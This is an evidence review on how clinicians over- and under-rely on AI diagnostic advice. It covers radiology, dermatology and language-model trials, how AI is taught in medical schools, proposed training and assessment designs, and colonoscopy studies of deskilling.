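Under-reliance has received less attention, perhaps because a clinician who ignores good advice appears to make an ordinary human error. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied it directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays in the experiment. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

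Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are easier to see in odds. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, and the AI's output is strong enough to multiply those odds by 9. The odds should become 9 to 3, or 75%. A radiologist who multiplies them only by 3 reaches 3 to 3, or 50%, and gives the AI's output too little weight.

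But multiplying by 9 is right only if the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. If both are responding to the same shadow on the image, the AI adds less evidence than the factor of 9 implies. A radiologist who overlooks this will be too confident when the AI agrees with them. In those cases the errors are in opposite directions and may partly cancel out.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist assisted by AI. This is a strong conclusion from one experiment, although *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment. People in both experiments gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. Estimates in the 2026 paper also suggest that people give AI more weight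 when they believe it is more accurate, which is one reason to show clinicians a tool's local error rates.

Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists in which Küper and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. The dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but they relied little on either.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence of under-reliance on language models. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through up to six difficult cases in an hour, either with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without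 it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial did not measure whether the physicians rejected good advice from GPT-4, and some may never have received it. The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 alone through several versions, while the physicians wrote their own. More than half of the physicians using the model had used such programs less than once a month or never. The result for GPT-4 alone also comes from just three runs through six cases that clinicians had already summarised. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30.

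Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, so the 92% is now mainly of historical interest. To learn why a physician with access to a better-performing model does no better, researchers would need a new trial that records the physician's diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, the answer itself and whether the physician then changed the diagnosis.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience seems to help clinicians resist wrong advice, though not completely. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced radiologists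 were also more likely to follow suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a category. However, the very experienced group had only five radiologists.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments of the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. For scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The three groups did about equally well alone, so the difference with the AI probably comes from how they responded to it. The experiment had few readers, and these results concern false alarms rather than missed aneurysms.

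A small 2026 preprint on autism points the same way. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues tested software that underlines relevant behaviours in a child's records and suggests whether the child has autism. Twenty-one clinicians, ten of whom had not completed their medical training, each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the software. They were right on 57% of decisions with it and 67% without it, but with so few clinicians and cases, the difference could be due to chance.

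When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training were right in none of four decisions (0%), compared with four of six (67%) for those who had finished. The software was wrong in only two cases, and in one of them the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. Even so, clinicians got that case right in two of six decisions with the software and three of six without it.

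The clinicians' confidence did not help identify these errors. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. Clinicians in training were more confident with the software than without it (an average of 1.15 versus 0.70) but less accurate (55% versus 65%).

It is less clear whether experience also makes clinicians reject correct advice. When the autism software was right, clinicians who had finished their training were right on 9 of 16 decisions and those still in training on 11 of 16, a difference too small to mean much. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no clear relationship between experience and agreement with the AI in everyday practice. This does not contradict the experiments, because an experienced radiologist who rejected more false alerts and accepted more true ones could have the same agreement rate as a less experienced colleague.

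### Are planted errors too common?

Researchers plant errors in the AI's suggestions because they can't measure over-reliance without them, but they plant far more than most tools make. In the second part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in Choudhury and colleagues' study, 52% were. One could object that no hospital would keep a tool that is wrong this often, so we can learn little about practice from the results.

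The objection that AI errs more often in experiments than in practice is weaker for false alerts than for missed disease. The brain-bleed program that Pedrini and colleagues tested in Geneva was wrong on about 7% of all scans, but 27% of its flags were false. A radiologist who looked only at flagged scans would have seen errors almost as often as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did. Only about 3% of the unflagged scans contained a bleed, so experiments in which the AI often misses disease resemble practice much less.

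Frequent errors in experiments could also make clinicians more suspicious than they would be at work. If so, the experiments understate over-reliance, since a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct negative results has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study learned after every case whether the advice had been right, and still accepted half of the wrong advice. On the other hand, participants in such studies know that no patient will be harmed, and they can't examine the patient or ask for another test. They may therefore check less carefully than in a clinic, which would make the experiments overstate over-reliance.

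In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review that covers several of these experiments, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right. The experiments are strong evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians, and one trial that Sánchez reviews found this among physicians trained in AI literacy. But they don't provide an over-reliance rate that a hospital could apply to its own staff.

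An experiment's overall accuracy transfers even less well than its over-reliance rate, because it depends directly on how many errors the researchers planted. If the tool in the 200-case example were right on 95% of cases instead of 80%, and A, B and C kept the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, A would score 91.5%, B 89% and C 64%. A would overtake B because B would have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct suggestions to reject. All three would do worse than the tool alone. At these rates of reliance, A and B score the same when the tool is right on 90% of cases, and B beats the tool only when the tool's accuracy is below 87.5%.

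A hospital therefore has to weight the two rates by its own tool's error rate before judging whether clinicians improve on the tool. Collecting enough of the tool's errors from ordinary work is slow. If the tool is right on 95% of cases, a clinician would have to read about 800 cases to see 40 wrong suggestions. Even with 40, A's over-reliance rate of 75% could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

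The silent trial makes reliance easier to measure because it has already identified real errors that the hospital's tool made on local patients. Staff can mix these with cases the tool got right and ask clinicians to read the set, recording a first opinion on each case before they see the tool's advice. Errors would still be more frequent in the set than in daily work, but they would be errors the tool actually makes, and the hospital would know how often it makes them.

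## Teaching medical students and residents

A hospital that builds such a case set to measure its clinicians could also use it to teach learners, by showing each one which wrong advice they accepted and which correct advice they rejected. Few medical schools seem to do this. Most teach students how AI works and what ethical problems it raises, and researchers who evaluate the courses usually ask what students know or how ready they feel.

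### How many schools teach AI, and what they cover

The best figures on how many medical schools teach AI come from *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025), by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). In its surveys, 88 of 166 schools (53%) covered AI in 2023, and 140 of 182 (77%) did in 2024. The number covering it in required courses rose from 61 to 107. The surveys count a school with one lecture on AI the same as a school that teaches it throughout the degree. Only three Canadian schools took part in 2024.

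Some secondary accounts cite a rise from 24% to 77% instead, but they disagree about whether it measures teaching or students' own use of AI. Kothari, in the blog post *Medical schools teaching AI wrong*, presents it as use "at one institution" but names neither the institution nor a study, and nobody seems to have published a study with those numbers. The 77% matches the AAMC's figure for 2024, which Lisa Howley of the AAMC, quoted by DHInsights, describes as the share of schools that report teaching about AI. The AAMC's figure rose by 24 percentage points, from 53% to 77%, so somebody may have mistaken the size of the increase for its starting point, though this is a guess. The AAMC's 53% and 77%, both shares of schools, are the figures worth quoting.

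*Perceptions and Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Students*, a survey of 167 students at six Ontario schools, found that 78.9% used generative AI and 53% used it at least weekly. Some used it to generate lists of possible diagnoses, so they were already getting diagnostic advice from a program, whether or not they had been taught to judge it.

The AAMC also asked which topics schools include in required courses. About 60 schools named basic concepts, and almost as many named social, ethical and legal issues, but only 41 named AI in the delivery of care. Fewer than half of the surveyed schools answered these questions, so the true numbers are probably higher. Only 30% of schools gave students secure access to an AI program, so supervised practice is difficult at the rest.

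Few medical schools publish how many hours they spend teaching students about AI. University Affairs, a Canadian higher-education magazine, asked 18 Canadian medical schools about their AI teaching and reported that the University of Saskatchewan had added four hours for first-year students. University of Virginia students practice using AI to diagnose fictitious patients and plan their treatment, according to the AAMC's *Medical schools move from worrying about AI to teaching it*.

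### Four proposals for a fuller curriculum

The AAMC's *Develop Curricula Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* advises schools to teach basic AI literacy to everyone, followed by content for each specialty. In radiology, that content would include triage systems and image interpretation.

*Stanford AI in Medical Education* describes Stanford's open library of teaching materials, which other schools can use directly. Zahedivash, Ravi and colleagues, who last updated the description in June 2026, note that they used language models to create the materials.

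*AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 articles on AI teaching in US medicine and found that courses tend to be short, isolated and aimed at specialties such as radiology. Calibrating trust and recognising automation bias received little attention. The paper's framework spreads the teaching of knowledge, practical skills and attitudes across a doctor's career, starting in the first year of medical school.

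*AI in UK Medical Education* (Tan, 2026) fits AI teaching into the outcomes that the General Medical Council, the UK's regulator of doctors, sets for graduates.

| | Hours | Content | Exercises | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC principles | None specified | AI literacy, interpreting outputs, limitations and bias, specialty uses | Role play, group projects, simulated work with AI | Recommends tests of knowledge and performance |
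| Stanford library | None in its description | Language models, clinical reasoning with AI, data security, law and ethics | Web modules, class activities, workshops | None in its description |
| AI-PACE | Spread over existing courses; the pilot is a four-week elective | How models work, accuracy measures, checking outputs, trust | Cases in which AI fails, explaining AI diagnoses to actors playing patients | Readiness questionnaire before and after the pilot |
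| UK proposal | None specified | Machine learning, bias, accountability, conflicts between AI and clinician | Case seminars, simulations with diagnostic tools | Written questions, practical exam stations, essays, workplace assessment |

Nobody has shown that any of these four approaches makes students rely on AI more selectively. The UK curriculum is an untested proposal. The AI-PACE pilot will measure readiness, although McGrath and colleagues themselves want researchers to measure behaviour and patient outcomes as well as confidence.

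Evaluations of earlier courses have the same weakness. McGrath and colleagues describe a three-day course for radiology residents that improved confidence and self-reported knowledge, and a four-week course for pre-medical students that improved scores on a knowledge test. *Medical students’ knowledge and attitude towards using artificial intelligence in medical education* reports, among other results, that the share of students who had heard of gamification tools rose from 20% to 69.3% after the teaching. Courses can evidently teach facts about AI, but a student who can define automation bias may still be influenced by it, as physicians with AI-literacy training were in the trial that Sánchez reviewed.

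It is also unclear what students should do when they disagree with a tool. Tan wants them to show appropriate professional judgement, and cites a 2024 survey in which 814 of 822 doctors said they would put their own judgement ahead of an AI recommendation. A doctor who always did this would gain nothing from a tool, even one that was right more often than she was.

### Three ways training can fail

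Never-skilling means trainees never acquire a skill because a tool did the work for them. Cottingham reports in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (July 2026) that Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and his team think this happens through three processes.

In "competency acquisition failure", students never learn to reason from evidence to a diagnosis because AI supplies the answers. A resident who has only seen head scans with the bleeds already marked may never learn to search the edges of the brain. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* similarly attributes "never-skilling" to trainees not working out diagnoses themselves.

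A "calibration deficit" means that learners don't know when to trust an AI tool's output and when to verify it. For example, a resident might read scans well but accept the tool's flag on a harmless patch of calcium without checking it.

"Metacognitive erosion" means losing the habit of monitoring one's own reasoning. A resident who has lost this habit no longer notices which of her conclusions are shaky, so she doesn't ask a senior colleague to check them.

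*From authoring to editing* describes a related risk called mis-skilling, in which trainees unconsciously adopt a program's errors. A teacher who shows trainees wrong advice therefore has to correct it before they leave.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. University Affairs describes the most relevant experiment, in which 40 first-year students in Ontario answered multiple-choice questions about eight difficult cases of kidney and urinary disease in children. They answered after reading each case alone, again after seeing ChatGPT's analysis, and again after discussing the case with their peers. They trusted ChatGPT more than their peers, even when its analysis was misleading or wrong.

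This looks like poor calibration. It doesn't show whether students who keep using ChatGPT fail to acquire a skill, which would take months or years to find out. First-year students also know very little about children's kidney disease, so trusting ChatGPT more than each other may have been reasonable on average.

### Unaided skill first, or the tool from the start?

Liu told Cottingham that students should demonstrate independent reasoning before they use AI as a clinical tool. Next they would practise finding and correcting its errors, and only then learn to work with it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly says that schools should perhaps restrict AI tools in clinical care until trainees reach basic competence.

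Laurah Turner's team at the University of Cincinnati built its first AI application for a clinical skills course in 2022, and students there now do AI exercises from first-year science courses to clinical placements. McGrath and colleagues also favour starting early, comparing AI with the physical examination, which 79% of US schools begin to teach within the first two months of the course.

People who think students should learn to diagnose without AI first can point to the Ontario students and to the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who were the least accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Both results suggest that novices are vulnerable to wrong advice. Neither shows that a period without AI would protect them, since experienced radiologists differ from novices in many other ways. Doctors who had performed colonoscopies with AI also did slightly worse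 when they went back to working without it, but they were already qualified.

The evidence for early use is also indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a 2025 randomised trial in which students with an AI learning platform scored 84.47 for academic performance, compared with 81.72 for the other students. Daily study time also rose by 41.5%, which could explain the gain, and the platform was a study aid rather than a diagnostic tool. Cottingham mentions another study in which error rates fell among radiology residents who had read X-rays with AI. Unless they also improved on X-rays they read alone, this doesn't show that they learned anything. Turner herself says that nobody has done a properly matched comparison.

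The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because much of the early use involves no diagnostic advice. Turner's team built an AI coach that guides students through reflective writing. AI can also play a patient, leaving the diagnosis to the student. A student at New York University told Cottingham that AI had helped him practise psychiatric interviews before he met patients.

For tools that do suggest a diagnosis, starting unaided seems safer. Residents can still learn to use the tool a year later, but they can't check its reading of a head scan if they never learned to read one themselves. A complete ban would be hard to enforce, though, because half of students use AI every week. Schools could instead require students to commit to an answer on each case before seeing the tool's advice. On the ward, supervisors could ask residents what they thought before they consulted the tool.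 McGrath and colleagues cite a proposal by Preiksaitis to add structured questions about AI use to existing case presentations, which needs no extra teaching time.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to randomly assign trainees to a year with or without AI diagnostic advice, then test everyone both unaided and with a tool that is sometimes wrong.

### A three-hour session

Nobody has tested the following session, which follows the order of the Ontario experiment but leaves out the peer discussion. Twenty radiology residents each read 40 head CTs from the hospital's archive, 20 of which show a bleed. The tool flags 14 of the 20 scans with a bleed and 6 of the 20 without one, so 3 in 10 flags are false and 3 in 10 unflagged scans contain a bleed. The tool made all 12 of these errors during its silent trial.

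The 28 correct suggestions matter as much as the errors. In several of the proposed exercises, including the failure cases in AI-PACE, students look for mistakes. If the advice is wrong in every case, students can do well by rejecting all of it, and they may carry that habit into the clinic.

In the first 15 minutes, the teacher explains what the tool is for and gives the residents its error rates on these scans.

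The residents then have 80 minutes to read the scans, or two minutes per scan. For each scan, a resident first records "bleed" or "no bleed" without seeing the tool's result. The software locks that answer and shows whether the tool flagged the scan, and the resident then records a final answer. At the end, each resident picks the eight scans they would most like a senior colleague to check.

During a 15-minute break the software prepares a report for each resident. One report might look like this:

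| | Advice right (28 scans) | Advice wrong (12 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right at the end | 22 | 5 |
| Wrong alone, right at the end | 4 | 0 |
| Right alone, wrong at the end | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong alone, wrong at the end | 2 | 4 |

This resident accepted 7 of the 12 wrong suggestions and rejected 2 of the 28 right ones. She read 30 scans correctly on her own and 31 with the advice, because she corrected four wrong answers but abandoned three correct ones.

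The next 40 minutes are for feedback, which should depend on the type of error she made. For the three scans where she gave up a correct answer, she needs to work out what changed her mind. For the two where she rejected correct advice, she should look again at the bleed or calcium she misjudged. On the other four, she and the tool made the same mistake, so she needs more practice reading scans. More suspicion of the tool would have helped only if it had made her look again.

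The eight scans she picked for checking show how well she monitors her own reasoning. If they include three of her nine final errors, she has only a slight idea of which answers are weak, because eight scans picked at random would include about two.

The residents then spend 20 minutes on ten new scans, three of them with wrong advice. Three scans are too few to judge one resident, but the whole class makes 60 decisions on wrong advice. To test whether the feedback works, a school could give half the class these ten scans before the feedback and the other half afterwards.

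The teacher uses the last ten minutes to explain how often the hospital's tool errs in ordinary work. Without this step, three hours with an unreliable tool could leave residents too suspicious of a good one.

Medical students need easier material, such as chest X-rays with obvious findings or short written cases. If they can't get perhaps three quarters of the cases right on their own, they have little basis for judging the AI's advice, and the session mostly measures what they haven't learned yet.

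### Examining learners

AI-PACE and Tan's UK proposal would both examine students in an OSCE (objective structured clinical examination), in which students move between short practical stations. Students would explain an AI-generated diagnosis to an actor at an AI-PACE station and interpret an AI-assisted result at one of Tan's. These stations test useful skills, but each has time for only one or two cases, which is too few to estimate how often a student over-relies on AI.

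A computer exam in the same format as the teaching session could test how well residents use AI advice. It would give separate marks for unaided accuracy, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, and residents would have to pass each one. Otherwise a resident who reads scans poorly could pass by following a good tool. The AI suggestions should also have a different error rate from those used in class, so that nobody can pass by remembering to reject about three in ten.

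An exam of 40 scans is too short to judge a resident fairly. If the AI is wrong on three of every ten scans, the exam includes only 12 wrong suggestions, and a resident who accepts 30% of wrong advice in the long run would have about a 12% chance of accepting at least half of them. With 30 wrong suggestions, that chance falls below 2%, but the exam would need 100 scans and take more than three hours. Ten scans a month for ten months would give the same total and let residents practise regularly.

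Spreading the exam out also lets the examiner vary the tool's accuracy. Tsuei (2026), in *AI Competency*, warns that trainees may keep relying on a model as it gets worse if they don't know that its performance can drift. One month, the examiner could make the tool less accurate without changing its label, then ask the residents whether they had noticed.

The pass levels are harder to set because nobody knows what over-reliance rate is safe. The hospital could give its qualified radiologists the same exam and use their scores as a guide, though the radiologists may over-rely on the tool too.

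Schools are not required to test any of this. McGrath and colleagues report that neither the body that accredits US medical degrees nor the one that accredits residencies has binding standards on AI. The AAMC planned to publish national competencies in autumn 2026, according to its page *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. Tsuei describes listing competencies as the first of four steps, and schools would still have to design the teaching, choose the assessments and decide what counts as a pass.

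## Training practising clinicians and preserving their unaided skill

A qualified radiologist can already read a head scan alone, so she needs less teaching than a resident does before using a new tool. She mainly needs to know how the tool behaves on her hospital's patients. Her hospital also has to make sure she can still read scans alone after several years of using it, because software sometimes fails and catching its errors takes the same skill.

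### Before a clinician may use the tool

Hospitals seem to publish little about how they introduce clinicians to diagnostic tools. One of the few frameworks for practising specialists comes from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE). Many of its members now use computer-aided detection, software that marks possible polyps on the live video during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel.

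*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues) sets out the society's six recommendations. Before adopting a tool, endoscopists should be competent without it, understand basic AI concepts, and have access to educational programmes that include practice on approved systems. Training should then teach them not to rely exclusively on AI, and teach them about automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program after seeing it make a mistake. Departments should monitor quality before, during and after the tool's introduction.

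At least 80% of the society's panel agreed with each of the six recommendations in the first round of voting. But the recommendations rest on expert opinion, because there were too few prospective studies to grade. None specifies a number of supervised cases or a pass mark.

*Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to advice, proposes a calibration phase in which new users work through a library of test cases chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. The study does not specify how this would work in practice.

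A hospital using a brain-bleed program like the one in Geneva could build that library from the silent trial. A radiologist would first learn the error rates on the tool's label, then work through perhaps 40 archived scans the same way as the residents in the teaching session. The set should include some of the thin subdural bleeds that the program tends to miss and plenty of scans it got right.

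Next, a colleague would supervise by checking the radiologist's first 100 or so reports. This can catch practical problems, such as a radiologist not realising that the program never analysed a scan. It is a poor test of selective reliance, because at the Geneva error rates 100 scans would include only about five false flags and two or three missed bleeds. The competence check therefore also has to use archived cases, and could take the same form as the residents' exam.

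After a software update, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same archived scans and retrain radiologists on those where the versions disagree. This would take much less time than repeating the full introductory training.

### A trial of physicians who had taken an AI course

European Union law addresses AI literacy, and a general course in it is easier to organise than an introduction to each tool. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had taken such a course.

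The trial ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unmodified suggestions. For the other 22, they planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients.

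The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, for their top diagnosis and for the next steps they proposed. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in marked the answers. The preprint gives these results:

| | Unmodified suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
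|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six patients, so they understate the effect of wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients for whom both received unmodified advice, the raw gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score implies a gap of about 23 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest never read its suggestions, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

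The most likely explanation for the gap is that the planted errors misled physicians despite their training. But the comparison group received good advice on those three patients, which probably raised its scores and may account for some of the gap. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked that help. A third group, working without ChatGPT, would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled.

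The trial also can't show what the training achieved, because every participant had taken the course. To find out, researchers would have to include untrained physicians and give some of them sound advice and others flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered the untrained physicians' scores by 25 points, the course would have prevented nearly half of the drop, but if it lowered them by 14 points, the course would have made no difference. Sánchez likewise notes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

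### The missing comparison

Other trials have the same gap because they included only trained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial with 60 participants. Sheikh, Alizai and colleagues later randomised 72 AI-trained physicians in a trial of a behavioural nudge.

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, came closer to the comparison that hospitals need. They divided physicians at a Japanese university equally between a trust-calibration group and a control group. The study used 20 cases based on histories that an AI system had taken from real patients. It was a quasi-experiment, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

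Mori and colleagues write that no study, in endoscopy or beyond, has addressed training clinicians to work with AI advice. That may be slightly too strong, given the Japanese experiment, but there seems to be no trial of feedback on each clinician's own errors. Choudhury and colleagues gave every participant feedback after every case, so the effect of that feedback is unknown. It also covered only single cases, rather than patterns in a clinician's mistakes.

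A hospital that requires a general AI course is therefore making a reasonable guess that it will help. Training on the specific tool is probably a better guess, because a radiologist who knows that a program misses thin subdural bleeds knows where to look. With only a general warning that AI makes mistakes, she can't tell which results to doubt.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Even a clinician who relies on a tool selectively could lose skill by practising less without it. The best-known evidence of this comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

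Four Polish centres introduced AI detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a larger trial. It then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those done on days when the software was off in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to give endoscopists time to get used to the software.

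The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69). They could not fully adjust for why patients had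 come, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

Workload is a more serious concern. The researchers counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, with and without AI, even after leaving out the first 400. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully whether or not they were using AI. Sánchez adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible causes. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never introduced the software, which would have helped to rule these out.

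It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). Endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Both outcomes were rare, so the study could easily have missed a real change. Still, going by these figures, the endoscopists seem to have been missing mainly less dangerous growths.

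If AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may have changed how they searched the screen without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. It would be surprising if they lost in three months an ability built up over 28 years. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. An endoscopist who gets used to waiting for the software's marks might keep waiting for them when it is off. That habit would harm patients just as much as lost ability, but it would probably be easier to reverse.

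### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which the Norwegian registry uses in place of the adenoma detection rate.

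| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with the software. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced endoscopists found clearly more or fewer polyps than before they used it, once the researchers adjusted the inexperienced group's results for differences between patients. The researchers found no deskilling, but they also did not find the lasting improvement they had expected.

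This contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the tool is removed. That would fit a change in habits, though nobody has followed the same endoscopists through both situations.

The experienced Norwegians may also have mostly ignored the software, which would have made them unlikely to become dependent on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists disliked its sound signal.

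Both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill. The Polish confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89, and the Norwegian interval for experienced endoscopists runs from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.8 falls within both intervals and would lower a detection rate of 28.4% to about 24%. This comparison is rough because the two teams measured different things. The Norwegian trial also had little data on inexperienced endoscopists, three of whom did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed.

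Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed detection rates for three years. Rates without the software did not decline after it was introduced, and endoscopists who already found many adenomas improved faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But endoscopists can improve over three years for many reasons, and such gains could hide a loss caused by the software.

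Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the later independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with the software. This is weak evidence against never-skilling, because one or two talented trainees in such a small group could account for the difference.

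There is very little evidence about deskilling outside colonoscopy. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveys how specialists who examine and treat the lungs with instruments perceive the risk, so it can't show whether anyone has lost skill.

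The evidence as a whole makes it plausible that clinicians look less carefully while they regularly use an AI tool, but it does not establish a lasting loss of skill. The risk is still large enough to justify precautions that take little time or money.

### Periods without the tool

Having clinicians work without the tool from time to time may not be enough to preserve their unaided skill. In the second period of the Polish study, endoscopists performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the AI caused the drop, this much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it.

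Longer breaks might work better. The Norwegian participants showed no clear loss of skill after the software was removed altogether, but the trial had no group that kept using it, so it isn't clear whether the break protected their skill.

Breaks from AI can also harm patients, because endoscopists may miss more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a department that did 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switched the software off for one in ten would miss adenomas in about eight more patients a year. The number would be lower if the software helps less in ordinary practice, as more recent studies suggest, and might be close to zero for endoscopists like the experienced Norwegians.

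Radiologists can practise unaided reading on archived scans without depriving any patient of the tool. They could also record a first opinion on some of each day's scans before seeing the tool's result, so the patient still benefits from it. Nobody seems to have tested whether either habit preserves skill.

### Periodic unaided tests

Testing can reveal deskilling but doesn't prevent it. A hospital needs a baseline from before the tool goes live, because a radiologist who scores 85% after two years of using it may have scored 85% all along. The silent trial is a good time to collect this baseline.

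In colonoscopy, departments can follow the ESGE's advice and monitor the detection rate, measuring it separately for procedures with and without AI. A combined rate could stay level while unaided skill declined, because the software would make up for the loss.

A single endoscopist's detection rate is too imprecise to reveal a decline like the Polish one. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power would take about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. One experienced Norwegian endoscopist's rate fell from 36.1% in 216 colonoscopies before the software to 28.5% in 260 after it, and even that drop could be due to chance. A department can pool its endoscopists' results to find a shared decline, but it should be cautious about telling any one of them that she has lost skill.

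Archived scans allow a fairer test of individuals, because every radiologist can read the same ones. The test would reveal a large loss of skill, such as a radiologist now missing a third of the bleeds she used to find. It might not detect the kind of decline reported in Poland, since people who know they are being tested probably search more carefully than usual.

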